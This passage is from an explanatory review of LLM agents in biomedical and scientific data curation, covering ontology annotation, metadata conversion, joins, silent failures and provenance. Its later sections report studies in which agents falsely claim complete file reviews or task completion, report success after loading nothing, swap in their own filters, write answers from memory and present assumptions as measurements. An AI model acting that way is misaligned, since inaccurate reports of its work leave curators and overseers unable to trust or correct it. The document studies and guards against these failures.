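The fourth measure, normalised information content, is higher when the closest term that two annotations share is more specific. With 1,000 annotations, a shared term that covers 500 of them scores log 2 / log 1000, or 0.10, and one that covers 10 scores log 100 / log 1000, or 0.67.

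Balhoff and Lapp count an agent as within the human range if the 95% confidence interval of its average lies within one standard deviation of the curators' average. All five agents met this criterion on nearly every measure. The three Claude models scored higher than two of the three curators on Jaccard similarity, partial precision and partial recall. The best curator, who also had the most training, scored clearly higher than every agent on Jaccard similarity and partial precision. The agents' Jaccard scores were about twice that of Semantic CharaParser, the rule-based program in the 2018 study.

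### How far to trust the phenotype result

The gold standard has been public since 2018, so the models' training data may include the answers. Balhoff and Lapp point out that the agents visibly searched the ontologies and compared definitions. The agents therefore probably didn't just recite the answers, but exposure to them in training could still have influenced which candidate terms they chose.

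The comparison with the curators is slightly uneven, with advantages on both sides. The three curators wrote the gold standard, which probably brought it closer to their own annotations. But they also revised the annotation guide while settling the gold standard, so if the agents received the revised guide, they had advice that the curators lacked when they annotated. A range based on three people is also a loose standard, because the more the curators differ from one another, the easier it is for an agent to fall between them.

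The gold standard is not the only defensible reading of the papers either. Dahdul and colleagues asked researchers who had written the original papers to rank five sets of annotations, without telling them who had made each set. The six who replied put the gold standard first for 21 of 55 character states. Its average rank was 2.55, barely better than the best individual curator's 2.62.

The averages also don't show how errors are distributed. An average similarity of 0.7 over 344 states could mean that every annotation is slightly imprecise, or that 241 are perfect and 103 have nothing in common with the right answer. These two datasets would need very different amounts of correction. A curator would need to know how many annotations were plainly wrong before publishing them, but the study does not report this.

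Balhoff and Lapp also ran two smaller, open-weight Qwen models on a laptop with the same skill and validator. Neither completed the task. The models invented identifiers, stopped using the validator or quit before finishing a publication. An agent can use a validator to correct its work only if the model keeps following the procedure.

The model costs much less per character than a human curator. At list prices, its input and output for one character cost about $0.26 with Opus 4.6 and $0.43 with Opus 4.7. Balhoff and Lapp estimated the human cost from timings in *Moving the mountain* (Dahdul, Dececchi and colleagues, 2015). Curators managed at most 13.5 characters an hour when they worked from the descriptions alone, and 1.84 when they had to consult the literature or the ontologies extensively. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $7.41 to $54.35 per character.

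The agents read the publications, so the upper figure is the closer comparison for difficult characters. But the agents' costs exclude human review. Five minutes of a curator's time per character would cost $8.33 at the same hourly rate, about 20 to 30 times as much as the model. Most of the saving therefore depends on how much of the output a curator has to check.

### Old metadata and repeated values

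Many archives describe their data in inconsistent wording. In *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent*, Hardi, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built for the Human BioMolecular Atlas Program (HuBMAP), which is mapping the human body at the level of single cells. The agent's task was to convert old metadata records, which describe how researchers produced each dataset, to the program's current standard.

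The agent first retrieves a template that lists the fields of the new record and the values each field allows. If a field requires an ontology term, the agent searches BioPortal, a repository of more than 1,200 ontologies, within the branch that the template specifies. In one record, the old value "NovaSeq" matched several sequencing machines. The agent chose "NovaSeq 6000" because another field named a reagent kit for that machine. The agent is instructed to leave a field empty if it cannot determine a valid value.

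Hardi and colleagues compared the agent with a prompt-only baseline, which used the same model, GPT-5.6-Terra, but had no tools. The baseline's prompt gave only the names of the fields and of the vocabularies. On 839 records that an expert had already converted, the baseline reached a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.51, while the agent reached 0.93 and 0.85. The gain was largest for fields that required ontology terms:

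| What the model had for ontology fields | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Names of fields and vocabularies only | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Full template, no term search | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Term search, no full template | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Full template and term search | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The search supplies valid terms, and the template helps the agent work out what belongs in each field. A curator who gives an agent an ontology search without field definitions would lose much of the benefit.

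These scores count every field in every record, 28,257 in all. Many values repeat across records. For example, all the RNA sequencing records have "RNA" as the type of molecule. If each combination of experiment type, field and value counts only once, 1,875 remain. Of these, 189 are blank, 1,486 hold other kinds of value, such as numbers and dates, and only 200 hold ontology terms.

Repeated values can distort an accuracy figure. Suppose 100 fields should contain "RNA" and ten others should each contain a different rare value. An agent that gets only "RNA" right is correct on 100 of 110 fields (91%) but only 1 of 11 distinct values (9%). When Hardi and colleagues gave each distinct value equal weight, the agent's recall on ontology terms fell from 0.80 to 0.67. The baseline's fell from 0.33 to 0.30, so the agent's advantage remained large. For the other fields, the agent's advantage in recall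 disappeared (0.84 for the agent and 0.85 for the baseline).

The higher figure is a fair estimate of how much work the agent saves in this archive, where curators may have to correct "RNA" a hundred times. For an archive with different values, 0.67 is a better guide.

The agent also entered fewer wrong values than the baseline (98 compared with 491, counting repeated errors once) but left more required fields blank (304 compared with 138). This is an improvement for the curator, who can list the blank fields in seconds but has to check a believable value to find out that it's wrong.

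The agent was right to leave some fields blank. In 205 cases, it followed the template's format rule, while the expert had kept an old sample identifier that broke the rule. After Hardi and colleagues excluded fields whose reference values broke the rules, the agent's precision was 0.95 and its recall was 0.89.

A local open-weight model did about as well as the GPT-5.6 models at choosing ontology terms here, in a single run on four of the twelve experiment types. It was a newer Qwen model than the ones that failed on phenotypes. This task is also easier than the phenotype task, because the template and search results narrow the choice and the agent doesn't have to build new expressions.

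### Decisions that follow a flowchart

Curators can narrow the choice further if they have written down how they decide. *GOFlowLLM* (Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues, 2026) uses the Gene Ontology's flowchart for microRNAs, molecules that silence genes by binding to the messenger RNA that carries a gene's instructions, to choose among three terms. The general term records that a microRNA silences a gene. One of the more specific terms adds that it blocks translation (the production of protein), and the other that it makes the messenger RNA break down.

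At each point in the flowchart, the model reads the relevant section of the paper and answers a yes-or-no question. One question is whether a reporter assay, an experiment that tests whether a microRNA acts on a particular gene, demonstrated the interaction. The software prevents any other reply, so the model can't invent an identifier. It also saves the model's reasoning and a passage from the paper for each decision, so a curator can find the step that went wrong.

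Curators agreed with GOFlowLLM's choice of term for 52 of 60 papers (86.7%). Five of the eight errors were in the blocked-translation part of the flowchart, where only 5 of 10 annotations were right. All 8 annotations with the general term were right, as were 39 of 42 for the breakdown of messenger RNA. The model usually went wrong by misreading qRT-PCR, a method that measures how much of an RNA is present, and so chose a term that was too specific. These groups are small, but the results suggest that curators should check blocked-translation annotations first.

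An agent's annotation can also differ from the reference because the rules have changed. GOFlowLLM reproduced the existing term for 34 of 42 papers that curators had annotated since 2022, but for only 25 of 110 older ones. The Gene Ontology had introduced a more specific term in late 2021, so many old annotations were correct but less precise than the new term allowed. When curators checked ten of the older papers against the current rules, they judged nine of GOFlowLLM's annotations correct. An agent could therefore help curators update old records after an ontology changes, which they often have no time to do.

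GOFlowLLM cut curation time per paper from about 30 minutes to between 5 and 10. In most cases, the curators found the model's reasoning detailed enough to decide without consulting the paper. Part of the time saved may therefore come from skipping a check that would catch errors, since a confident account of a misread experiment could convince a curator who doesn't read the paper. The method also suits only decisions that curators can reduce to a few questions. GOFlowLLM covers three of about 26,000 terms for biological processes.

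### When the ontology has no suitable term

Describing new findings sometimes requires terms that do not exist yet. In the 2018 phenotype study, each curator added between 72 and 129 provisional anatomical terms while annotating with access to the publications. After discussion, 111 anatomical terms and 20 quality terms were added to the public ontologies. Balhoff and Lapp's agents used ontologies that already contained these terms, so the agents never had to recognise that a term was missing.

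To test this, Zhang and colleagues hid rare Gene Ontology terms from the search tool in FlyAOC, the fruit fly benchmark. This affected 124 of the 770 gene functions that agents had to find. The agent, running GPT-5-mini, could use another term or describe the missing one in words. Its similarity-weighted recall was 48.4% for the hidden terms and 55.4% for the available ones.

The agent did this less well than the small gap suggests. Much of the score came from partial credit for nearby terms, such as "heart development" in place of "adult heart development". The agent proposed only 49 descriptions of its own. A language model matched 44 of them to some Gene Ontology term, but only 6 matched the hidden term exactly, and the average similarity was 0.19. This test used only one small model, so newer models may do better.

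When an ontology has no exact term, a nearby one is a reasonable stopgap, but it looks the same in the table as an exact match, so curators don't see that the ontology has a gap. A skill can prevent this by telling the agent to mark each term as exact, broader or missing in a separate column and to copy the paper's wording beside it. The curator can then use the rows marked "broader" or "missing" to decide which new terms to request.

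## Cleaning, converting and joining data with code

Once the rows of the fasting table use standard terms, the curator can clean the values, convert them to common units and join them to other tables. Agents usually do this by writing and running scripts.

A script avoids the errors a model can make when it handles thousands of numbers as text. Its calculations are exact apart from tiny rounding errors, and the curator can read and rerun it. In *Schemas That Hold*, Rankothge, Hodgkins and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, to load five public biomedical datasets into databases, five times each. The largest dataset held 34.7 million values. The agent preserved every value exactly in 24 of the 25 runs. In the other run, it loaded nothing but reported success.

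A script can run without an error and still perform the wrong operation. For example, it might take log2 of a column that already holds log2 fold changes. A value of 2.0, which means a fourfold increase, then becomes 1.0, which means a doubling. Negative values, which represent decreased expression, have no real logarithm, so they become missing values. NumPy prints at most a warning and continues.

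### A join that loses 120 samples

Suppose a study has 1,000 mouse liver samples, numbered 0880 to 1879. One file holds the measurements, and a sample sheet records which mice had fasted. Someone opened the sample sheet in a spreadsheet program, which treated the identifiers as numbers and dropped the leading zeros. Sample 0880 is now 880 in the sheet, but the identifiers from 1000 to 1879 are unchanged.

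The agent loads both columns as text and joins the files by identifier. An inner join, the default in much common software, keeps only the rows whose identifier appears in both files. Here the join returns 880 correct rows and no error. The 120 missing samples have the lowest numbers, so they are probably the oldest. If the laboratory processed the fed mice first, the join has removed mostly fed mice.

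If the script loads one column as text and the other as numbers, pandas, the usual Python library for tables, stops with an error instead of joining them. The obvious fix, converting the number 880 to the text "880", clears the error but still loses the sample.

A few extra lines in the script expose the problem:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Distinct identifiers in the measurement file | 1,000 |
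| Distinct identifiers in the sample sheet | 1,000 |
| Rows after the join | 880 |
| Measurements without a partner | 120 (0880, 0881, 0882 …) |
| Sample sheet entries without a partner | 120 (880, 881, 882 …) |

The row count shows that samples are missing, and the two lists of unmatched identifiers show why. But checking only the row count can miss the loss. A left join, which keeps every measurement, matched or not, returns all 1,000 rows but leaves 120 of them without a fasting status. Duplicates can also hide the loss, because the inner join returns 880 + 120 = 1,000 rows if the sample sheet lists 120 of the matching samples twice.

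To repair the join, the script can pad the short identifiers to four digits. It should then test that every padded identifier exists in the measurement file and that no two samples now share one. Rankothge and colleagues built a loading pipeline with a similar rule, which accepts a reconstructed identifier only if all of its values exist in the other table. The pipeline also requires that

rows prepared = rows loaded + rows set aside

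and undoes any batch for which the two sides differ. In the example, 1,000 = 880 + 120, so the 120 samples go into a list with a reason instead of disappearing. Some unmatched identifiers are legitimate, for instance if the laboratory excluded a contaminated sample, so a person should look at the list before the script drops anything.

Agents make such errors in practice. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) re-examined agents' failures at building data pipelines and lists inner joins that drop valid rows among them. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on public life-science data with planted faults. In one genetics task, almost none of the genetic variants in the two files match, but the analysis still produces a plausible link between genes and a disease. Agents averaged 32.8 out of 100 on the group of tasks that includes this one.

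### Units, missing values, duplicates and batches

*Chem-PerturBridge* (2026) combines experiments on how drugs change gene expression, and describes converting all doses to micromolar, all times to hours and all genes to one version of the Ensembl gene database. A script can catch a unit error if the values have a known total. For example, gene expression in transcripts per million should add up to about a million for each sample, so a total of 100 million means the values are a hundred times too large. Other unit errors are harder to see. An allele frequency is the share of gene copies in a population that carry a variant. If a file stores 0.5% as 0.5, the value looks like a valid frequency of 50%. Only frequencies above 1% produce an impossible value greater than 1.

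**Missing-value codes** can be mistaken for measurements. *Chem-PerturBridge* records the number of cells behind each sample and enters −666 when no count is available or meaningful. Suppose 980 samples have 500 cells each and 20 have the code. A script that doesn't recognise the code gives an average of 477 instead of 500, which looks normal. A filter that requires at least ten cells would do more damage, because it would remove every sample from experiments in which nobody counted the cells.

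Joining two files multiplies duplicate rows. If sample 1204 appears twice in each file, the join returns four rows for it. But deleting rows with a repeated identifier can destroy real data. Rankothge and colleagues had an early export of a COVID-19 dataset that labelled proteins and gene transcripts only by gene symbol, and some symbols covered several measurements. Their pipeline set aside 32,453 rows with a repeated identifier. The values in these rows differed, which showed that the export lacked an identifier column.

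A batch is a group of samples that a laboratory processed together. Measurements can differ between batches for technical reasons, so if a script loses or mixes up the batch labels, an analyst may mistake a technical difference for a biological one. Identifiers can also be ambiguous without a group label. In another of the five datasets, the same subject numbers recur across seven cohorts, so a join must use both cohort and subject number to avoid mixing up different people.

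The data sometimes show that a label is wrong. One DISCERN task contains a sample labelled male in which XIST, a gene normally active only in female cells, is highly active and Y-chromosome genes are silent.

After a file is converted to another format, a script can compare the two versions. *CytoWave* (2026), which trains a model to predict how cells respond to treatments, describes counting, in each version, the cells, the genes and the distinct values in every metadata field. A dataset enters the collection only if all the counts match. This catches lost rows and merged categories, but it would miss zeros lost from identifiers, because 1,000 identifiers without their zeros are still 1,000 distinct identifiers. The script should therefore also compare the identifiers themselves.

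### Filters that the agent chose itself

An agent may also replace the filter that the curator asked for with its own. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested agents on 97 tasks built from published studies in omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. It divided the tasks into 662 steps and gave the agent each step as a new message in the same session. A program compared the agent's answers with the published results. Without feedback, the average scores of 12 models ranged from 0.43 to 0.57 out of 1.

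A language model described the failed attempts, and software grouped similar ones, covering 42% of the failures. For every model except Grok 4.3, the agent returned more than the step required in 37% to 55% of the grouped failures, such as a fixed number of top genes for every group of samples. In another 22% to 34%, the agent replaced the stated criterion with its own. For example, one agent tested only its own list of candidate genes instead of the whole dataset. Grok 4.3 wrote the answer from memory in half of its grouped failures. Shaked and Nagisetty did not compare the language model's descriptions with human judgments, so these shares are approximate.

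Scores fell by 0.06 to 0.12 between the first step and the second, and steps that depended on earlier answers scored lower than independent ones. A wrong filter in an early step could cause this, although the dependent steps may be harder. When agents could retry after feedback that an answer had failed, average scores rose by 0.09 to 0.13. Some of this gain may come from guessing, since an agent can loosen a threshold until its gene list passes.

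A curator can catch many wrong filters by having the script print each condition with the number of rows before and after it. The printout makes it easy to see, for example, that the script filtered on "p-value below 0.05" when the skill specified "adjusted p-value below 0.05".

### Failed analyses that look successful

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, examined how often a failed analysis looks like a successful one. They ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its plan against its code and results, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 of them. In 405 of those runs (69.8% of the zero scores and 38% of all tasks), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and did not report a failure. It delivered nothing on another 84 tasks.

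Yan and colleagues sorted the silent errors into five categories: using the wrong part of the data (scope or selection errors), reshaping or combining data wrongly (transformation errors), making faulty calculations, producing faulty output, and presenting data that the agent invented or could not support. In one task, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table with 25 rows instead of 5.

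Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a program that runs the agent's operations and checks them against what it has recorded about the data. The agent submits each operation in a fixed form that names the input tables. RADAR records facts such as the columns, the row counts and the values the agent has looked up, as well as how much of each source the agent has inspected.

RADAR rejects an operation that conflicts with these records. If they show that a country column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the two values. If the agent has seen only part of the column, RADAR allows the filter, because "United States" might appear further down. It also rejects a merge of two tables without a matching condition, unless the agent explicitly requests every combination of rows. After this rejection in the ranking task, the agent paired the entries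 by rank.

If a join or filter returns no rows, RADAR warns the agent and shows the values involved. An empty result can be correct, so the agent decides what to do. RADAR also uses a language model to repair some database queries that fail with an error, and discards a repair if it uses different source data.

With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR reduced silent errors from 405 to 289 while also reducing undelivered results from 84 to 24. SilentGuard, the harness tested on faulty databases, instead avoided wrong counts mainly by withholding answers. On KramaBench, a benchmark whose questions require combining files from fields such as archaeology and biomedicine, RADAR scored 0.723, compared with 0.532 for the best of six other agents and 0.768 for human experts. On DABStep, a set of financial tasks, RADAR's accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 32.9% for DS-STAR, but on the easy tasks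 it was lower, at 80.6% compared with 86.1%.

Transformation errors fell most, from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, while errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can test whether a value exists in a column, but it usually can't determine which years or samples the user meant. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. Removing the initial step that finds and inspects the sources raised the number to 409, so that step mattered at least as much as the checks.

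RADAR still left silent errors in 27% of tasks. Its rules would probably allow the join that loses 120 samples, because that join has a matching condition and returns rows. In one task, RADAR helped an agent recover a year of data that an inner join had dropped, but the agent had noticed the missing year through its own inspection of the data.

The tasks test data analysis, so the rates may differ for curation. Some failures may also come from faults in the benchmarks. *ELT-Bench-Verified* found that its benchmark had marked correct output as wrong because of ambiguous instructions, different number formats or duplicated rows in the reference answers.

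### Plausible but wrong results in astrophysics

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source research agent, on 18 astrophysics tasks. In 14 of them, the agent had to write code for CAMB, a program that calculates the expected pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Each set-up had ten attempts per task. An attempt scored zero if it produced no usable file. Otherwise, its score was the accuracy of the settings multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting curve.

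| Set-up | Attempts with a usable file | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

Without the documentation, the agent usually produced a file, but most of the numbers in it were wrong. In about 47% of attempts, the agent got the settings at least roughly right but the curve wrong. Supplying the documentation raised the score nearly sixfold.

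Even with the documentation, the agent failed on two tasks almost every time without reporting an error. In one, it usually left out a setting that controls the scale of the output, so the values were wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, it correctly calculated a separate value for each angular scale but then averaged them into a single number. The documentation did not state the conventions for these outputs. A curator can specify the unit and shape of every output column in a skill.

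The other four tasks were small research projects, with five attempts each. In one, the agent had to use supernova data to estimate the amount of dark energy and the Hubble constant (the current expansion rate of the universe). Its dark energy estimates agreed with the published value. But these data cannot determine the Hubble constant without an independent measurement of distance. The agent's estimate only reflected the range of 50 to 90 that it had assumed at the start, yet it reported the estimate as a measurement. Rawat and Flek count estimating the Hubble constant as a departure from the task, but their prompt explicitly asked for it. The agent's fault was failing to warn the user that the data could not determine it.

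In another project, the agent estimated the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy five times. The estimates differed by a factor of almost 800, and none was close to the published value. The agent mentioned an unusual shape in its plots in one attempt, but it never warned that the results were physically implausible. It did not volunteer a known problem with its results in any of the four projects.

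The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and made few attempts per project, so its failure rates do not apply to current agents. Newer models notice more problems but do not always adjust their conclusions. Huang and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on analyses with planted problems. Agents earned full marks for recognising the problem in 425 cases, but in 126 of these (29.6%) they earned only half marks for reflecting it in their conclusions.

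### Preparing public omics data

Cleaning, converting and joining all come together when a curator prepares a public omics dataset for reuse. LatchBio, which supplies curated data and software to biotech companies, built latch-curate for datasets that measure gene expression in single cells. Workman (2025), in *latch-curate*, gives the company's own account of its six steps:

1. Ordinary software downloads the paper, the metadata and the supplementary files.
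2. An agent builds the count matrix, a table of how many copies of each gene's RNA the researchers detected in each cell.
3. An agent proposes thresholds for removing poor-quality cells.
4. Ordinary software normalises the counts, corrects for batches and groups similar cells.
5. An agent names the cell type of each group with terms from the Cell Ontology.
6. An agent maps details such as disease, tissue and treatment to standard terms.

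Building the count matrix takes curators the most time because every laboratory arranges its files differently. The agent writes code and revises it until the matrix passes a set of tests. For example, every gene must have an Ensembl identifier, and no cell or gene name may occur twice. The tests that Workman quotes concern names and identifiers, so they would not detect counts attached to the wrong sample. At the end of each step, a curator reviews the results and either approves them or returns them to the agent with comments. A task can run for 5 to 30 minutes, so one curator can supervise several datasets at once.

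The company developed the prompts and tests while curating about 200 datasets by hand. Workman claims large gains in speed and accuracy but gives no figures, and says that benchmarking is ongoing and full automation is out of reach. However, a LatchBio press release claims that the tools make curation about 40 times faster and can fully automate it in some cases, but it also gives no supporting data.

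LatchBio has since published tests of general agents, but these tests do not cover latch-curate. In early 2026, the best model solved 52.8% of the 394 single-cell problems in LatchBio's *scBench*. In November 2026, LatchBio gave 38 agent configurations 49 evaluations based on public proteomics data, and the best configuration passed 49.7% of its runs. The company sells a specialised alternative, so it benefits if general agents look weak.

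DISCERN, by university researchers, tests data preparation more directly, with 79 such tasks. Of these, 64 have planted faults, such as contaminated samples or mismatched chromosome names ("1" in one file and "chr1" in another). Another 7 have unusual but valid features, and 8 are clean. The eight models tested earned full marks in 60.8% of attempts.

The agents did much worse on the clean datasets, correctly accepting them in only 19 of 64 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score for data preparation but accepted just one of the eight clean datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. Because most of the tasks contain a fault, an agent that suspects every dataset can still score well. If 90 of 100 datasets in a real archive were clean and agents raised false alarms as often as they did in the benchmark, a curator would have to investigate about 63 clean datasets to find at most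 10 faulty ones. Eight clean datasets are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but the results are a good reason for curators to include clean data when they test an agent.

Rankothge and colleagues tested whether the databases their coding agent built would stay correct. A database can reject a second measurement for the same sample and gene, or a measurement with no matching sample, but only if its designer sets those rules. The agent set all of them in 17 of 25 runs. The prompt had not explicitly asked for the rules, so a prompt that did might raise this number. In another test, the researchers gave one tumour sample two conflicting subtype labels. In all three runs, the agent designed the table to accept both labels as valid, and one of its reports did not mention the conflict.

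In the developers' own pipeline, language models propose a structure for the database but never handle the data. A fixed program tests each proposal with up to 39 kinds of check, a human reviewer approves it, and ordinary code loads the data. Ten of the 25 first proposals failed a check. The pipeline repaired nine, and a one-line comment from the reviewer fixed the tenth. None of the nine errors planted in the data passed without a record. Most runs cost less than a dollar, similar to the coding agent. The developers chose the planted errors themselves and had used three of the five datasets during development, so new data could expose faults that the checks miss.

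The checks also could not fully replace knowledge of the study. One dataset contained samples from three body sites for each of 54 people. In all five runs, the proposed structure passed the checks or the pipeline repaired it, but the structure still had no separate table of people. Each time, the reviewer had to explain that the subject number identified a person, not a sample.

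## What the agent did and what it says it did

A job like the fasting table can take hundreds of tool calls, and most curators rely on the agent's closing message to find out what happened instead of following each call. The model writes this message from whatever is in the prompt at the end of the run. If a script printed "412 rows", the model can copy the number, but if nothing printed a count, or compaction removed the printout, it may still write a plausible one.

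An agent may report, "I read all 50 papers and extracted 3,180 rows," when it opened only 44 of the papers. It may send the same message when one of those 44 files is a publisher's error page, from which it wrote a row anyway, or when the table has only 3,062 rows because it removed duplicates after its last count.

### How often closing messages are wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports from real programming sessions with the records of those sessions. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the record supported.

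They also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated how well the task had gone. In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code had discarded every command that began with a comment, and all of them did.

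*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to reading papers. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. Every collection fitted into the models' context windows. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent gave a misleading account, either claiming to have read everything or not mentioning that it had left files unopened.

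The table gives percentages of runs for five of the models and for all 12 together.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| All 12 models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

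Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. When the prompt required agents to share the work with subordinate agents, they opened more files, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading. A language model classified the claims, while the counts of opened files came from the logs. Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its row covers 40 runs instead of 100. The test did not include newer models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.

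An agent's report seems more reliable when it admits a problem than when it claims success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports on building and improving other agents with records of the work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with them. In four cases, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. A data-cleaning agent could make the same mistake if it changed a filter after the last run and then reported the old row count.

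*MCAIR* (2026) points out in its definition of the problem that these mismatches are not evidence that the agent intended to deceive. A curator can compare the message with the record without deciding whether the agent meant to deceive.

### Skipped pages and drifting counts

*PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out literature reviews. A coordinating agent in Claude Code passes each step to one of 15 specialised agents, which save their results as files. The coordinator checks that the expected file exists and has the right form before starting the next step. Cruz and colleagues audited the saved files from two reviews, one on chatbots in university teaching and one on AI tools for literature reviews.

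The review of AI tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The search agent was instructed to request every page of results from each database. It instead fetched result pages with a web tool that truncated long replies, so it captured only the first five or six records from most queries to OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly works. It also dropped many off-topic records before screening without logging them, so the review's 94% acceptance rate for screened papers isn't evidence of a precise search.

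Because of the same shortcut, the "abstract" column held one-sentence paraphrases of 43 to 109 characters instead of the actual abstracts. A screening agent used these paraphrases to decide which papers to include. A validator that tests whether the column is empty would pass them all, but a minimum length would have caught them.

The final dataset contained 123 papers, but the files made by the agents gave three other totals:

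| Where the count came from | Included papers |
|---|---|
| Screening agent's summary | 114 |
| Screening agent's table of topics | 117 |
| List of screening decisions | 125 |
| Final dataset | 123 |

The list of decisions contained 125 accepted papers, but another agent lost two of them when it merged the records. A curator who dismissed the mismatch as careless writing would have missed this loss. The totals of 114 and 117 matched neither the list nor the dataset, because an agent had written them without computing them. The system's reviewing agent caught none of these discrepancies.

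In the chatbot review, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the coordinator recomputed the counts from the list of decisions at every step, and the screening totals stayed consistent. Some other numbers still varied. For example, one agent counted 13 studies of older chatbots and others counted 19, because they defined the group differently. The first search was also incomplete because a setting asked for about 200 papers, so the agent took only the first page of results for each query. But it logged the total hits for each OpenAlex query, which ranged from 18,336 to 94,521, so the shortfall was easy to find.

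The recount probably helped, but the two reviews also differed in model and topic. The audit covers one system and one run per topic. Cruz and colleagues disclose that the model that conducted the chatbot review also wrote the published description of that review, using the saved files.

### Error messages turned into findings

When a step fails, it can leave an error message where the next step expects data. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines this problem in one personal-assistant system, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner summaries of notes and news. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed but the automatic checks reported no problem. In four of them, the system turned an error or misplaced text into fluent but false output. Wu calls these four failures "fail-plausible".

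One of the four began with a malformed character in a web page. A nightly job was sending about 290 notes to a language model to look for common themes. The character cut one request short, and the server replied with an error. The job printed the error on the same channel as its results, so the next program stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a theme from the notes. The model that wrote the digest received many such lines and produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this analysis to the owner as a routine report. The most important repair was a single redirection operator, which sends error messages to a separate channel.

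Accurate text can cause the same trouble if it lacks a label. In another incident, the model received an unlabeled list of papers related to the owner's project, announced that the project had released a new version, and invented a source for the news. In a third incident, a model call failed and a backup script filled a weekly review with leftover headings. The script then recorded in the status file that the model had written the review. It wrote that status whatever had happened.

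In the fasting job, a download script could save a publisher's "access denied" page as `paper_31.txt`, and the extraction agent would then receive that page instead of the paper. The script can prevent this by checking that the text contains the paper's title before saving it, and by recording failed downloads in a separate list.

Wu, who owns the system, found about 70% of the silent failures by reading its output. More than 4,000 software tests and 827 other checks had missed most of them. These shares come from a single system with an unusually attentive owner, and the collection of incidents leaves out any failure that a test caught immediately. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which also helped write the incident reports and the study.

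An agent can also absorb an error while reading a scientific paper. Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026), in *From Data to Theory*, asked an agent to find Kuhn's equation, which relates the energy gap of a chain-like molecule to its length. When the agent ran on GPT-5, it extracted only one character from the PDF, recognised that the step had failed and took the equation from the web version of the paper. With GPT-4, it treated a retrieval error message as valid output and carried on. The two versions of the agent ended up with different equations:

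GPT-5 (correct): ΔE = (h²/8mL²)(N + 1) + V₀(1 − 1/N)

GPT-4: ΔE = (h²/8mL²)(N + 1) + V₀

Here ΔE is the energy gap, h is Planck's constant, m is the mass of an electron, L is the length of the chain and N is the number of electrons shared along it. V₀ is a constant that the agent fits to the data. The GPT-4 version lacks the factor (1 − 1/N) but fitted the data almost equally well, with an R² of 0.9764 compared with 0.9770 (1 is a perfect fit). Fitting had adjusted V₀ to compensate for the missing factor, so the mistake could not be detected from the quality of the fit.

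The study tested one agent framework with two models on four relationships, and the failed retrieval occurred in only one of them. GPT-4 is also an old model, but the incomplete search with Sonnet 4.6 shows that a much newer model can still build on a damaged reply.

### A record made by the software

Checking an agent's account requires a record that the agent did not write. Most harnesses already log tool calls, and Smyth and colleagues used such logs to count opened files. But logs are limited as provenance records because they can run to thousands of lines and may not show what a data file contained before the agent overwrote it.

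*Scrub Data* (2026) describes a system that records each change to a dataset together with the program that made it. It works with existing agents such as Codex and Claude Code:

1. The curator copies the raw data into the project. This becomes the first version, and no later step changes it.
2. The curator asks for a change. The agent writes a self-contained Python script and submits it to a server instead of editing the data.
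3. The server runs the script on the current version. If the script stops with an error, the server creates no new version.
4. If the script finishes, the server checks that all the output files exist. It saves them as a new version, along with the script, the original request, the name of the person who made it and a list of the affected files.
5. The curator inspects the result on a screen that the agent has built for this kind of data, then accepts it, undoes it or asks for another change.

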